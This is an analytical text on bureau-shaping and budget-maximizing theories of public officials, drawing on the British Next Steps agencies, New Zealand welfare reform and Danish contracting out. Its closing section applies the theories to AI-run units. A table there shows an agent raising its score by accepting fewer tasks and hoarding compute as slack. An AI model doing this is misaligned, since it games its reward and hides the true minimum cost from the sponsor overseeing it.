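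The argument about collective action also applies to reshaping an agency. In the example, five officials failed to campaign for a larger budget because each would have gained an expected $1,000 at a cost of $3,000. If a campaign for hiving-off had the same cost and each official again raised the chance of success by 10 points, none would campaign alone unless success was worth more than $30,000 to them. Dunleavy's argument works if reshaping is worth much more to senior officials than growth, or if fewer of them need to cooperate. Both conditions are plausible, since the gains go mainly to the senior officials who would plan the change. But neither condition follows from the fact that reshaping affects the work people do, and a new structure can be as much a shared benefit as a larger budget.

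### When would officials accept a smaller budget?

The most distinctive prediction of Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model is that senior officials may accept, or even propose, a smaller total budget, which Niskanen's budget-maximizer would never willingly do. Dollery and Hamburger infer that, over time, each bureau would grow steadily under Niskanen's model, while under Dunleavy's, departments would separate services from policy and small policy agencies would multiply.

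Suppose the example department hives off everything except a policy staff that costs $20 million. A new public agency takes over the other $80 million of running costs, along with the benefits, the training contracts and the grants to councils. The effect on the department's accounts depends on how the new agency gets its money.

| Budget, $ million | Before | New agency funded through the department | New agency funded separately |
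|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Bureau | 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Program | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Super-program | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Core as a share of program | 10% | 2% | 100% |

With separate funding, the accounts look as Dunleavy would expect. The program budget falls by 98 percent, and the department spends the remaining 2 percent on its own staff and offices. Its super-program budget does not fall, provided that the department still sets the rules for the new agency and the councils. By setting those rules, officials keep their influence over how others spend the money.

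When the money still passes through the department, the same reform leaves its program budget unchanged and lowers the core share to 2 percent. James (2003) explains in *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall* that British executive agencies that did not charge customers mostly got their budgets from the parent department. A researcher who looked only for smaller program budgets and higher core shares could therefore miss a successful reshaping. Figures on staff and on how officials spend their time would help reveal it.

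With separate funding, the rule about growth also implies, oddly, that senior officials in a policy agency with a core share of 100 percent should want a larger budget, perhaps to hire more analysts. Dunleavy's claim that they like small units suggests they would stop seeking growth fairly soon, but the model gives no specific size.

The slack model makes a different prediction about hiving-off. Suppose the $80 million of running costs covers work that the new agency could do for $60 million. The old department had $20 million of slack, and an official who wanted slack would fight to keep it. A bureau-shaper might give up the slack to be rid of the routine work. If the work had no slack, an official who wanted only slack would not mind losing it. The most useful evidence would therefore come from officials who volunteer to give up routine work with slack in its budget.

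The two motives overlap if slack includes an easier working life. An official who finds it tiring to manage benefit offices could regard their removal as a perk. In Niskanen's 1975 formula, however, perks depend only on the amount of output and slack, so two jobs with the same output and slack are equally attractive, even if one consists of drafting laws and the other of handling complaints. Dunleavy added officials' preferences about the kind of work they do.

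The model also predicts disagreement within agencies. Junior staff in the benefit offices have good reason to oppose a cut that their seniors accept. Dunleavy expected lower ranks to adapt more slowly, because they know less about changes outside the agency. They might still expect growth after it had ended, or remain cautious once their agency could expand.

Events gave Dunleavy some reason to look beyond budget maximization. The American government froze the total number of federal employees from 1977 to 1980. Britain froze civil service numbers in 1979 and then planned to cut them by 7 percent over three years, mainly by shedding routine services. Dunleavy argued in 1986 that overexpansion could not be built into bureaucracy if a change of political will was enough to reverse it. But a cut does not show what officials wanted, because they may have tried to maximize their budgets and lost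 to determined politicians. The same problem arises when the bureau-shaping model is used to explain a reform that ministers ordered. A smaller department is evidence for the model only if senior officials proposed the change, helped to design it, or gave way more readily than budget maximizers would have.

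## Did senior officials create Britain's Next Steps agencies to suit themselves?

In February 1988 Margaret Thatcher announced that the British government would move as much of its executive work as it could into agencies. Executive work means delivering services, such as paying benefits or running prisons, rather than advising ministers on policy. The plan came from the Efficiency Unit, a Cabinet Office team that worked for the prime minister, and took its name from the unit's report, *Improving Management in Government: The Next Steps*. Dunleavy expected senior officials to want to hive off work in this way, so the reform is a good test of whether they wanted it and how much say they had in it.

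### The reform

According to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back*, the Efficiency Unit wanted the central civil service to become "a relatively small core" that served ministers and managed departments. That core is close to the small policy agency in Dunleavy's model, except that the officials in his model prefer to do little managing.

According to James, two features defined a Next Steps agency. First, it was partly separate from its parent department, with its own budget and freedom from daily intervention by ministers. Second, its chief executive, who won the job in open competition, was personally responsible for meeting targets the department set, and part of the chief executive's pay depended on the results. Some agencies, called trading agencies, earned their money by charging customers.

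The agencies spread quickly. Greer (1994), in *Transforming Central Government*, counted 89 by April 1993, employing about 45 percent of all civil servants. The government hoped to pass 90 percent by the end of 1995 but never came close. In 2001, some years before the agencies declined, 126 of them employed 57 percent of civil servants.

Many of these agencies were not entirely new. James (2001), in *The 'Next Steps' agency model in UK central government 1988-1998*, classified the 155 agencies set up by 1998. In 69 percent, the work was already somewhat separate from the rest of the department, and in another 14 percent the reform mostly changed the label. Only 14 percent were what he called pure cases, in which the reorganization went furthest. Most senior officials therefore gave up work that they had already kept somewhat separate. Though few, the pure cases are important because they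 included the largest agency, the Benefits Agency.

### What bureau-shaping implies about Next Steps

Dunleavy did not discuss Next Steps at length, so Marsh and colleagues derived three propositions from his model. If the model is right, senior officials care more about advising on policy than about managing, they encouraged the creation of the agencies, and the agencies relieved them of management, leaving them more time for policy.

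The interviews had already cast doubt on the first proposition, because some officials enjoyed management and others wanted a mixture. On the second, Dunleavy had claimed that most senior officials endorsed the government's strategy, many enthusiastically. He expected opposition mainly from the parts of the Treasury that controlled spending, since agencies would gain more freedom to move money around. His evidence for the officials' enthusiasm was a newspaper article based on a journalist's interviews with civil servants, which Marsh and colleagues took to mean that he saw some value in interviews.

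### What senior officials remembered

Marsh and colleagues interviewed 77 people from the Home Office and the departments of Trade and Industry, Social Security, and Energy. Sixty-five percent had worked in Whitehall, the center of British government, both before and after 1988, so they could compare the two periods.

None of the interviewees thought permanent secretaries had gained a larger policy role since the reform, and over 80 percent thought their management role had grown. One permanent secretary estimated that policy had fallen from about half of his time before Next Steps to less than 30 percent afterwards, while management had risen from 20 to 30 percent and visits to agency offices took another 10 percent. He welcomed the change. Another found that he now spent much of his time making his agencies work together, a task the reform had created.

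A later reform, the Senior Management Review of 1994–96, pushed policy work further down the ranks by removing a layer of management. The Department of Trade and Industry lost 59 senior posts in two years, 27 percent of the total. It is hard to see why senior officials would have designed a reform that abolished so many of their own jobs, and the pressure for it again came from the center of government. But the interviews began only in 1996, so interviewees' recollections of the growth of management probably mix the effects of this review with those of Next Steps.

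The interviewees were just as clear that the push for reform came from Thatcher. A former Home Office official said that it would have taken a brave minister to stand up to her once she had decided. Her support gave great power to Peter Kemp, the civil servant who managed the program. Kemp recalled that the rest of Whitehall had received the report with "a dull thud". How quickly departments then acted depended on their ministers. Officials at Trade and Industry did nothing at first, but their minister, David Young, was keen on agencies and soon put the department at the front of the queue. Officials at Social Security wondered whether a token response would stop the minister and the center from pressing them, but decided that it was more expedient to do something big.

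No senior official in the study thought that the initiative had come from the civil service, although Kemp and the people who wrote the report were civil servants. The interviews show that officials in the departments did not start the reform, but they do not show how much those officials influenced its design.

The sample has other limits. Marsh and colleagues chose it for a broader study of change since 1974, not just to test Dunleavy's model. Two-thirds of the interviewees had retired, and only 25 of the 77 had reached the top grade, although the clearest findings are about the job of a permanent secretary. British civil servants learn to say that ministers decide and officials carry out their decisions. That may well be what happened in 1988, but officials who had quietly steered the outcome would have a professional reason to describe it the same way.

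### James's revised model

James agreed that Dunleavy had neglected politicians, and added them to the model. In his version, senior officials want as much policy work as possible, but they also like their department to have a large budget for routine services, as long as running those services doesn't take up their time. They prefer a department that is formally responsible for services but whose top officials give those services little attention. British departments were much like this until ministers lost patience in the 1980s and demanded better management.

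Officials then had two ways to satisfy their ministers. They could manage the services themselves, or they could pass the services to agencies with managers of their own. Here is how an official might spend his time under each arrangement, with invented figures:

| Arrangement | Who manages the services | Official's time on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old department | Nobody senior, for most of the time | 50% |
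| Department with agencies | Agency chief executives | 30% |
| Hands-on department | The senior officials themselves | 15% |

An official who wants policy work will defend the old department for as long as he can. Once ministers rule it out, he will support agencies because the alternative is worse. His time on policy then falls from 50 to 30 percent, much as it did for the permanent secretary above, even though he chose the best option left. The third proposition can therefore fail even when officials shape the reform in their own interest.

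Nobody has observed the case in the last row of the table. In *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform*, Marsh, Richards and Smith (2004) objected that a claim about how much managing officials would have done without the reform cannot be disproved. They are right that the evidence does not test it, but a researcher could in principle compare departments that set up agencies early with departments that kept their services in-house under the same political pressure, and see where senior officials did more managing.

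James also explains why officials did not need to campaign for agencies. The staff of the Efficiency Unit could further their careers by inventing reforms that departments would actually carry out. A plan that forced senior officials to run benefit offices would have met resistance, while one that left the policy staff in place had a better chance. This avoids much of the free-rider problem in Dunleavy's model, because a few people in a central unit did the work and everyone else only had to accept the plan. But Greer describes the fairly young people who wrote the report as believers in management who thought the civil service had overvalued policy skills. They may have produced a plan that suited senior officials whose priorities they did not share.

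A confidential note from January 1988 gives some support both to the view that ministers drove the reform and to the view that officials did. In the note, *Improving Management in Government*, the head of the Home Civil Service, Robin Butler, recorded that ministers had agreed the previous October to commit themselves wholeheartedly to Next Steps. They had chosen the first of the options set out in a paper by Butler's predecessor, Robert Armstrong.

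The details of the note left senior officials a good deal of control. Departments would normally make the first selection of work to move into agencies, and work that closely mixed policy with execution would probably not qualify at first. If a chief executive missed his targets, the permanent secretary would make the final decision about his career after consulting the minister. Setting up an agency inside a department would not usually require a new law, which removed one of the obstacles that critics of Dunleavy had pointed to. The Treasury also protected itself by insisting that nobody could change controls on spending or pay without its agreement.

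Departments had to consider selling a service, contracting it out or abolishing it before they proposed an agency. They were to prefer privatization unless there were compelling reasons against it. An agency kept the service and its staff in government, so it may have appealed to officials partly as protection against these more drastic options. A budget-maximizer who feared privatization could have accepted agencies for the same reason.

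### What the figures can show

*The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies* (2003), the last chapter of James's book, compares his bureau-shaping model with what he called the public interest perspective, the official view that ministers planned the reform to improve services and that civil servants neutrally carried it out. The public interest view implied that about 95 percent of civil servants would end up in agencies, and the bureau-shaping view implied between half and three-quarters. The actual figure in 2001 was 57 percent.

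This is closer to James's prediction, but the range is wide. The government could also have missed its target because some services were hard to separate or because it sold them. James lists 16 agencies that passed to private owners or managers.

James also found that, after the reform, an average of 70 percent of each department's senior officials worked in the parent department. This is consistent with bureau-shaping, which predicts that senior officials will want to work near the minister. But policy posts tend to be senior, while most of the people who process benefit claims are junior, so a reform that moved jobs by function, regardless of officials' preferences, could also have left most senior officials at headquarters. James accepted that where officials end up working is not enough to show what they prefer. Their choices between headquarters and agency posts of the same grade and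 pay would be better evidence.

The spending figures are less direct evidence of motives. Between 1988 and 2001, central government's administrative spending rose by 17 percent after inflation. James regards this as a failure of the public interest view, under which the reform should have saved money. But total spending rose by 32 percent over the same period, so administration's share of it fell. Ministers could also have sincerely expected to save money and been wrong.

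Inside the agencies, James expected officials to behave like Niskanen's budget-maximizer, pushing up both output and costs. The evidence is mixed. Between 1995–96 and 1997–98, real administrative costs fell by an average of 5.3 percent in agencies funded by their departments and rose by an average of 8.2 percent in trading agencies. The fall is hard to reconcile with budget-maximizing, unless the agencies tried to grow and the Treasury stopped them. Costs in trading agencies may have risen only because they had more customers to serve.

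### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement comes partly from asking different questions. Marsh and his colleagues mostly asked why a large reform happened when it did, and they credited Thatcher's determination. James asked why the reform created agencies instead of making senior officials manage their departments more closely. Politicians could have caused the reform while officials influenced its form.

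The studies also covered different ranks. Marsh and colleagues had their strongest evidence on permanent secretaries, while James's figures included officials down to Grade 5, four grades lower. One Grade 5 official at Social Security said he met ministers face to face without passing his advice up through his superiors. His job had become more like the kind Dunleavy expected senior officials to want, while his permanent secretary's had become less like it. But permanent secretaries had more power over the department's structure in 1988, so the gains at Grade 5 are weak evidence that the people who benefited had arranged the change.

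The deeper dispute is about evidence. Both studies used interviews, but James gave more weight to what officials did than to what they said. He reasoned that people can say things without giving anything up, while choosing usually means giving up the alternatives. He also reasoned that the Cabinet Office officials who praised Next Steps were responsible for making it succeed.

Officials' choices can also be a misleading guide to what they wanted, as James acknowledged with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is best for them and both end up worse off. For example, two permanent secretaries might both prefer to keep their departments whole. If neither volunteers to create agencies, the reform fades away, which is worth 3 to each. If only one volunteers, he wins the prime minister's favor, worth 4, and the other is left with 1. If both volunteer, each gets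 2. Volunteering is better for each of them whatever the other does, so they both do it and get 2 instead of 3. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they had wanted agencies all along. The Social Security official who talked about expediency seems to have been closer to this position than to that of an enthusiastic reformer.

The two sides debated this in the *British Journal of Political Science*. Keith Dowding and Oliver James, in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004), saw the earlier criticism as part of an attack on rational choice theory, which explains political events by assuming that people pursue their goals as well as their circumstances allow. They thought interviews were unreliable evidence of what officials wanted. They also argued that a rival approach could claim to be better only if it made different predictions that the evidence supported.

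In their reply, Marsh and colleagues said that all data have flaws and that they had checked interviewees' accounts against one another and against written sources. They were astonished that anyone could think actions were a better guide to preferences than such accounts, since people often do things they don't want to do. They wanted to explain one reform as fully as possible, including how the people involved had understood it and how it grew out of the efficiency drives of the early 1980s. They did not want to offer a predictive model of their own.

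They also argued that the bureau-shaping model was wrong about budgets. It predicted that officials would protect core budgets and let program budgets fall, but by the mid-1990s the government was cutting core budgets. James's figures show a similar fall in administrative costs in the late 1990s, although those costs rose over the whole period. A researcher could therefore support either side by choosing different years, and in both cases ministers may have overruled officials.

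The same goes for the argument that officials lost policy advice work to consultants and political advisers, a shift Marsh and colleagues saw after 1997. Officials in 1988 could not have known this. If they accepted agencies in the hope of doing more policy work, they made a mistake, as Marsh and colleagues had allowed in their first article, but their plan is still evidence of what they wanted. However, many of the interviewees said they had suspected at the time what the reform would do to their jobs, which counts against the idea that they had this hope.

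### Who gained from the Benefits Agency?

The Benefits Agency took over the payment of social security benefits in 1991. The work was routine and large in scale, and Dunleavy classed the department that gave it up as a transfer agency. By his theory, its senior officials should have been glad to lose the work.

Claimants gained in some ways. The agency developed its own pay, grading and working practices, and James reports that it processed claims faster. But staff pay was linked to targets, and staff concentrated on what the targets measured. Control of fraud and error suffered in the early 1990s, and fraud and error still amounted to about 7 percent of the social security program in the middle of the decade. About a quarter of the people entitled to the agency's main benefits did not receive them, and the agency made only a limited effort to reach them. Ministers had chosen the targets,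 so the neglect of this work may reflect ministers' priorities more than the staff's.

By 2001 the agency's administrative costs had risen 9 percent in real terms since it started, and its program costs had risen 13 percent. These figures cannot show whether slack increased, because nobody estimated the minimum cost of the work in either year.

The gains to senior officials at headquarters are hard to find. One of them told Marsh and colleagues that the permanent secretary, Ann Bowtell, spent most of her time on management and delivery. An earlier permanent secretary had put the agencies' chief executives on the department's main board, where they discussed long-term plans for customer service and information systems. He thought this gave everyone a clearer idea of where the department was going. But it also meant that the board was again dealing with agency business, which, on Dunleavy's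 theory, senior officials had been trying to move away from headquarters.

The separation also damaged policy work. The agency and headquarters shared information poorly, which contributed to a serious failure over state pensions. James argues that the government overlooked earlier trouble with arm's-length bodies, such as nationalized industries, partly because the reform had begun as a bureau-shaping strategy. That may be so, but ministers convinced that government should be run more like a business could have overlooked it just as easily.

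### Who took the blame for the prisons?

The prisons are harder for Dunleavy's theory to explain. Running them is routine, stressful and politically dangerous, so by his argument the Home Office's policy officials should have been the first to want them moved to an agency. Several people told Marsh and colleagues that these officials opposed the move. A senior employee of the new agency said that career civil servants saw the prisons as central to the Home Office and worried that they would lose the chance to take jobs there and would no longer be the people who knew best how to run them.

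Ministers decided whether the Prison Service would become an agency. Douglas Hurd, Home Secretary from 1985 to 1989, had no interest in the change. His successor, David Waddington, suffered politically from the 1990 riot at Strangeways prison in Manchester. According to a senior Home Office official, the next Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, then saw an agency as a way to distance himself from an organization that could ruin his career. In this account, the politician wanted to be rid of troublesome work that his officials wanted to keep.

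The officials' resistance fits another part of Dunleavy's theory better, because a prison service is a delivery agency, with the kind of budget he expected senior officials to value. Under his model, Home Office officials therefore had reasons both to keep the prisons and to let them go, and the model does not predict which would be stronger. The Home Office also gave the new agency responsibility for policy within the prisons, which bureau-shapers should have tried to keep. *Reinterpreting agencies in UK central government*, a doctoral thesis, found more generally that agency staff start policies and help develop them, so the distinction between policy and delivery is a poor description of their work.

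The distance gave ministers little protection. In 1995, after a series of escapes, Home Secretary Michael Howard dismissed the agency's chief executive, Derek Lewis, who had come from outside the civil service. They had quarreled over who was responsible for the failures. James reports that the affair damaged Howard's reputation for competence. Most other agencies avoided public disputes, because their chief executives learned to pick up informal signals from ministers, and departments seldom used their power to end a contract.

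James did not think that ministers' wish to avoid blame explained the reform as a whole. British ministers had rarely resigned over poor administration even before 1988, so in most cases they did not need an agency to protect them. Baker may still have wanted protection after a riot, but his motive in one department is weak evidence of why Thatcher's government adopted the reform everywhere.

### Preference or opportunity?

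An earlier attempt at the same reform helps separate what officials wanted from what they could do. In 1968 the Fulton Committee, an official inquiry into the civil service, recommended giving departments' work to accountable units with clear objectives. Edward Heath's government set up a few such units in the early 1970s, including the Property Services Agency. The idea then lost momentum, which Marsh and colleagues attribute to the conservatism of senior officials and to ministers who did not push hard enough.

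The Fulton report of 1968 offered senior officials a respectable way to shed routine work, and they did not take it. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of bureau-shaping, unless officials' preferences changed a great deal over the next 20 years. It fits James's version, in which officials keep the old department until ministers make that impossible. It fits the view of Marsh and his colleagues equally well, because officials who obey determined ministers would also have resisted in 1968 and given way in 1988.

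These two explanations differ over what officials would have done if ministers had insisted on hands-on management instead. The closest test of this was the Financial Management Initiative of 1982, which was meant to make departments pay more attention to costs and results. James says ministers were still unhappy about how little attention senior officials gave to management. This suggests that many officials would rather give up services than manage them. But the initiative may not have had the backing that Thatcher gave to Next Steps, and with weaker pressure even officials who didn't mind management could have gone on as before.

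Officials might also have accepted agencies out of duty. Marsh and colleagues found that even those who opposed the reform thought they should carry it out if an elected government insisted. Such officials would have accepted a different reform just as readily, so their cooperation is not evidence of what kind of work they enjoyed. James concluded that officials acted from both interest in their own work and a belief that a separate policy staff was the best way to make policy.

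There is reasonably good evidence that senior civil servants could influence the reform, since they wrote the options for ministers and helped choose which services would become agencies. The evidence that they used this influence to get work they preferred is much weaker. Home Office policy officials had an obvious reason to welcome an agency for prisons, but the interviews suggest that many of them would rather have kept things as they were.

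## Does bureau-shaping explain other cases of shedding public functions?

The British evidence did not settle whether senior officials wanted to give up services or merely accepted the loss. New Zealand offers a sharper comparison because a single reform in the late 1990s took services away from two large departments, and senior officials had pushed for it in one but fought it in the other. Shaw tested Dunleavy's model on both, using the departments' accounts and 22 interviews with ministers and senior officials.

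### Two departments in New Zealand

Politicians started the reform in December 1996, when the National Party and New Zealand First signed a coalition agreement. In it they promised a Community Wage, an unemployment benefit paid in return for community work or training. They also promised to combine the Department of Social Welfare's benefit offices with the Department of Labour's employment service, but did not specify the details.

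Social Welfare supplied many of those details. On its advice, ministers extended the Community Wage from the long-term unemployed to everyone of working age on a benefit, which raised the number of people covered from about 83,000 to 354,000. This strengthened the case for a merger, and ministers also accepted the department's view that the merged service should stand alone. A budget-maximizer who favored a merger would presumably have tried to take over the employment service. Social Welfare's senior managers instead gave away their own benefit offices. They had been open for some years about wanting to shed the department's services.

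The Department of Work and Income opened in October 1998. A year later, Social Welfare's child protection work moved to another new department, and the remaining staff became a small Ministry of Social Policy.

| | Social Welfare | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| What senior officials wanted | To shed services | To keep services |
| Staff before the reform | 5,980 | 2,196 |
| Staff after the reform | Under 200 | 843 |
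| Core share of program budget before | Very small | One third |
| Core share of program budget after | Nearly all | Just under a quarter |

Social Welfare's program budget almost vanished. Its core budget had been fairly steady during the 1990s, but by 2000 the new ministry spent 15.7 percent as much on staff as the old department had two years earlier. The result was the small policy agency that Dunleavy's model predicts.

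Labour's core share fell because it lost more than half its employees but kept buying services from other organizations. Only 52 of its remaining staff worked in its policy unit. Its officials had warned against extending the Community Wage and moving the employment service, because they thought the department's policy advice would suffer without information from the people who ran the service. They may have valued policy work as much as the officials in Dunleavy's model do, but this gave them a reason to keep a service rather than hive it off.

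The two budgets provide a partial defense of Dunleavy's model, though Shaw does not make this argument. Labour's core budget was a much larger share of its program budget than Social Welfare's was, so its officials had more to gain from a large department, although they did not give this as their reason.

Social Welfare and Labour had both put their services into separate units in the early 1990s. This made the later separation easy for Social Welfare, but Labour did not want to give up its units. Such a reorganization is therefore weak evidence that officials plan to shed functions. Shaw adds that even Social Welfare's officials may have had other motives, such as a belief that specialized organizations would perform better.

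The reform also illustrates Shaw's objection that the model neglects ministers. Senior officials at Social Welfare conceded that they would probably have failed without the coalition agreement. The Cabinet also overruled both departments by making the merged service a government department, when they had wanted a more independent public body. In April 2001 a new government announced that it would merge Work and Income with the Ministry of Social Policy, which had existed for 18 months. Shaw found no evidence that ministers had asked the officials concerned.

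### What became of the British agencies?

Most of Britain's Next Steps agencies have gone too, though more slowly. According to Civil Service World, their number peaked at about 140 in 1998 and had fallen to 37 by 2018. They employed 78 percent of civil servants at their height and 25 percent in 2018. The 78 percent figure seems to include bodies that worked "on Next Steps lines", such as the Inland Revenue, the tax authority. This probably explains why it is so far above the 57 percent that James reported for 2001.

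Some agencies merged, and departments took others back. The center of government also withdrew some of the agencies' freedom over pay and grading. Ministers could do this easily because the agencies had no basis in law. Tony Blair's government, which took office in 1997, was more interested in making public bodies work together than in separating them.

Dunleavy's original model does not easily explain reintegration. If senior officials had escaped routine work that they disliked, they should have resisted its return. In James's version, they might welcome it if ministers have lost interest in management, because taking the agencies back might restore the old arrangement, in which senior officials kept the services but gave them little attention. But if ministers insist that senior officials run the services themselves, those officials will have even less time for policy than they had with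 agencies.

Reintegrating an agency can therefore also be bureau-shaping, but only if ministers have stopped demanding that senior officials manage. Testing this would require data on how officials spent their time before and after an agency was reintegrated. Counts of agencies and staff don't show this, and without such data James's version fits both the rise of the agencies and their decline.

The purpose of an agency also changed. Elston (2014), in *Not So 'Arm's Length'*, compared the language of the 1988 report with parliamentary debates, interviews and official documents from the reforms that began in 2010. The report presented agencies as a way to free managers from central rules and ministerial interference. By 2010, ministers were defending agencies by arguing that ministers controlled them directly. The government therefore left agencies out of its review of "quangos", the British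 name for public bodies that work at a distance from ministers.

The Department for Education had no agencies before these reforms. It then set up four, with about 1,350 staff, to carry out its enlarged responsibilities, many of which had belonged to quangos. One of the four, the Standards and Testing Agency, took over school tests from a quango that the government had abolished. The department calculated that running the tests itself would offer the same financial value, but it chose an agency because the public might suspect ministers of interfering if the department ran them directly.

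Creating the testing agency brought work closer to ministers, whereas creating the Benefits Agency had moved work away from the department's headquarters. Treating every new agency as hiving-off would miss this difference. The testing agency might still suit a bureau-shaper, who could influence school tests without administering them, but the department's worry about public confidence is enough to explain the choice. Elston studied how people described agencies and accepted that only fieldwork could show whether daily practice had also changed.

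### Who decided which bodies to close after 2010?

The coalition government that took office in 2010 proposed 496 closures, mergers and other major changes to public bodies. Dommett (2015), in *Finally recognising the value of quangos*, called the result "bureau-shuffling" because the government reduced the number of bodies but gave up relatively few of their functions. *Bonfires and Barbecues* similarly found that the government had put reform ahead of abolition, although its program was more ambitious than any other in recent British history. Much of the work evidently continued in other organizations, so the number of closures is weak evidence that officials had shed it.

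*Agency termination in the UK* (2015) found that advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types of public body to be on the government's list for abolition or merger. A body's age also made a difference, but political turnover did not. The number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in a later count, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, which covers a report by the Institute for Government, a think tank.

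Bureau-shaping could explain the closure of advisory bodies. The theory holds that senior officials prefer policy work, and advisory bodies compete with them for it, so officials might be glad to see these bodies close. But a government that wants to announce many closures also has good reason to start with advisory bodies, since closing one doesn't interrupt a service that the public uses. Evidence that the advisory work had passed to departments' own policy staff would favor bureau-shaping, though it would not prove that officials had arranged the transfer.

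Research over longer periods points more clearly to politicians. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author, Oliver James, also revised Dunleavy's model, followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and their replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on government funding had some protection.

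A minister who wants to make a mark has a reason to care which minister set up an agency, but senior officials who want to avoid routine work have no obvious reason to. The result is also hard to reconcile with the official view that governments reorganize to improve services. It does not rule out bureau-shaping altogether, since officials may have influenced what replaced an agency after a minister had decided to end it.

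*Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty 2016) found that a change of governing party did not affect the risk that a British agency would close. This is compatible with the findings of James and colleagues, because departments often get a new minister from the same party. Closures were more common under right-wing governments and under governments with heavy debts, while regulators that governments had set up to make their promises credible tended to survive. The effect of debt suggests that saving money was one motive. Bureau-shaping officials could take advantage of such pressure, but the study did not measure officials' preferences.

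Governments may also behave differently when they reorganize many bodies at once. *Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization* sets out a theory of such reforms and applies it to data from Britain. In this theory, a government decides how independent each body should be, how to organize it and what to do with its functions, and each choice has different political drawbacks. The theory centers on the government's accountability, which ministers also gave in 2010 as their reason for wanting more control. The pattern of closures fits politicians' interests better than officials', although none of these studies measured both.

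### Contracting out

Dunleavy expected officials to shed routine work partly by contracting it out, and local governments allow comparison of many similar organizations. Shaw cites a 1992 study by S. Albin of councils in Australian cities, where senior managers used competitive tendering to shed manual workers and take on more supervisors and professionals. A manager who cared only about savings might also have replaced manual workers with contractors, and would have needed supervisors to check the contractors' work. The rise in professional staff therefore suggests bureau-shaping but does not show that the managers' own preferences caused it.

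A Danish study, Bhatti, Olsen and Pedersen's *The effect of Administrative Professionals on contracting out* (2009), came closer to a test by separating different kinds of public employees. It found that municipalities with more administrative professionals contracted out more. Public employees in general appeared to have the opposite effect, but this was partly because contracting out reduces the number of public employees. A municipality that hires a private firm to do its cleaning needs fewer cleaners of its own.

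Djøfbladet's *Flere djøfere fører til mere udlicitering* (2009), an article in the magazine of a Danish union for such professionals, reports that the research covered 271 municipalities from 2002 to 2006. The researchers gave two reasons for the result, and only the second is bureau-shaping. The first is that running a tender takes specialized skills. The second is that contracting out gives professionals interesting work and career opportunities, because somebody has to monitor each contract and eventually renew it.

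Professionals' skills and their tastes would each lead municipalities with more professionals to contract out more, so the correlation doesn't show which is the main reason. If it is skills, professionals should make the most difference where contracts are difficult to write; if it is tastes, where the existing work is dull to manage, even if the contract is simple. The correlation could also arise because councils that have decided to contract out hire professionals to handle the tenders.

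The same research found that richer municipalities contracted out more than poorer ones, which counts against the idea that councils do it mainly because they are short of money. Lene Holm Pedersen, one of the researchers, suggested that a council must be able to afford staff who can write the tender documents. Political ideology also influenced how much municipalities contracted out.

Petersen, Houlberg and Christensen (2015), in *Contracting Out Local Services*, used spending data from all 98 Danish municipalities. They found that ideology influenced contracting in social services but not in technical ones. If parties do not fight over technical services, officials may have more freedom over them, so those services might be the best place to start testing bureau-shaping. The study examined ideology, financial pressure and municipal size, but not officials' preferences.

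### When hiving-off has matched the model

Of these cases, New Zealand's Department of Social Welfare fits bureau-shaping most closely, and several conditions there favored it. Ministers had promised a reorganization without deciding what it would look like, so officials had room to influence it. Most of the department's money went to claimants, which gave officials little reason to value a large budget. The benefit offices were already separate enough to detach, and senior officials were willing to make welfare policy without running the offices that carried it out.

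Officials' willingness to hive off a service may be the hardest condition to meet, because those who like policy work will do so only if they think they can do that work without the service. The labour department had the same ministers and had also put its services into separate units, but its officials believed that good policy advice depended on running the employment service. Home Office officials similarly feared losing their expertise on prisons.

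Contracting out also requires people who can write and supervise the contracts, as the Danish results suggest. None of these conditions protects the new structure once ministers change their minds. New Zealand's policy ministry stopped being separate as soon as a new government wanted to reunite policy and services.

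## Which assumptions of these models hold for AI-run units?

An AI-run unit is a part of an organization in which AI agents decide how to use a budget of money, computing power or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). For example, a software company might give a group of agents 500 million tokens a month to fix bugs. The company is the sponsor, and the fixed bugs are the output.

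Niskanen, Migué and Bélanger, and Dunleavy wrote about human officials. There is no known direct test of their models on AI-run units, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. Some of the models' assumptions fit these agents better than others.

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI-run unit? |
|---|---|
| The sponsor gives a grant, and nobody in the bureau may pocket what is left | Yes, if the unit gets a fixed allotment |
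| Officials gain pay, promotion, perks or pleasant work | No, but training and scoring can have similar effects |
| The sponsor does not know the minimum cost | Partly, because it can measure spending exactly and run cheap tests |
| The sponsor has no other supplier | Often not, because it can try another model |
| Officials share the gains from a larger budget but bear the cost of campaigning alone | Only if the sponsor scores each agent separately |
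| Officials have stable preferences | Uncertain |

### What could take the place of pay and perks

An AI agent draws no salary, seeks no promotion and has no office. Hadfield and Koh (2025) add in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents, unlike most people, have no inherent dislike of work. The human reasons for wanting a large budget, an easy day or interesting policy work therefore do not apply directly to them.

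An agent's behavior still depends on how people train and instruct it. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high score. The scoring rule can then serve as Niskanen's reward structure, in which β measures how strongly an official's rewards favor output and γ how strongly they favor slack. A score that counts completed tasks acts like a high β. It also acts like a high γ if spare compute raises the agent's chance of success by letting it retry a task.

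Suppose a unit has enough compute for 120 attempts. Each attempt at a task succeeds 60 percent of the time, regardless of earlier results, and the unit can recognize a success. Two attempts give an 84 percent chance of success, which the sponsor considers good enough. Each task therefore needs a minimum of two attempts, and any further attempts are slack.

| Tasks accepted | Attempts per task | Expected successes | Expected score if each failure costs 5 points | Slack, in attempts |
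|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 40 | 3 | 37.4 | 24.6 | 40 |
| 30 | 4 | 29.2 | 25.4 | 60 |
| 24 | 5 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 72 |

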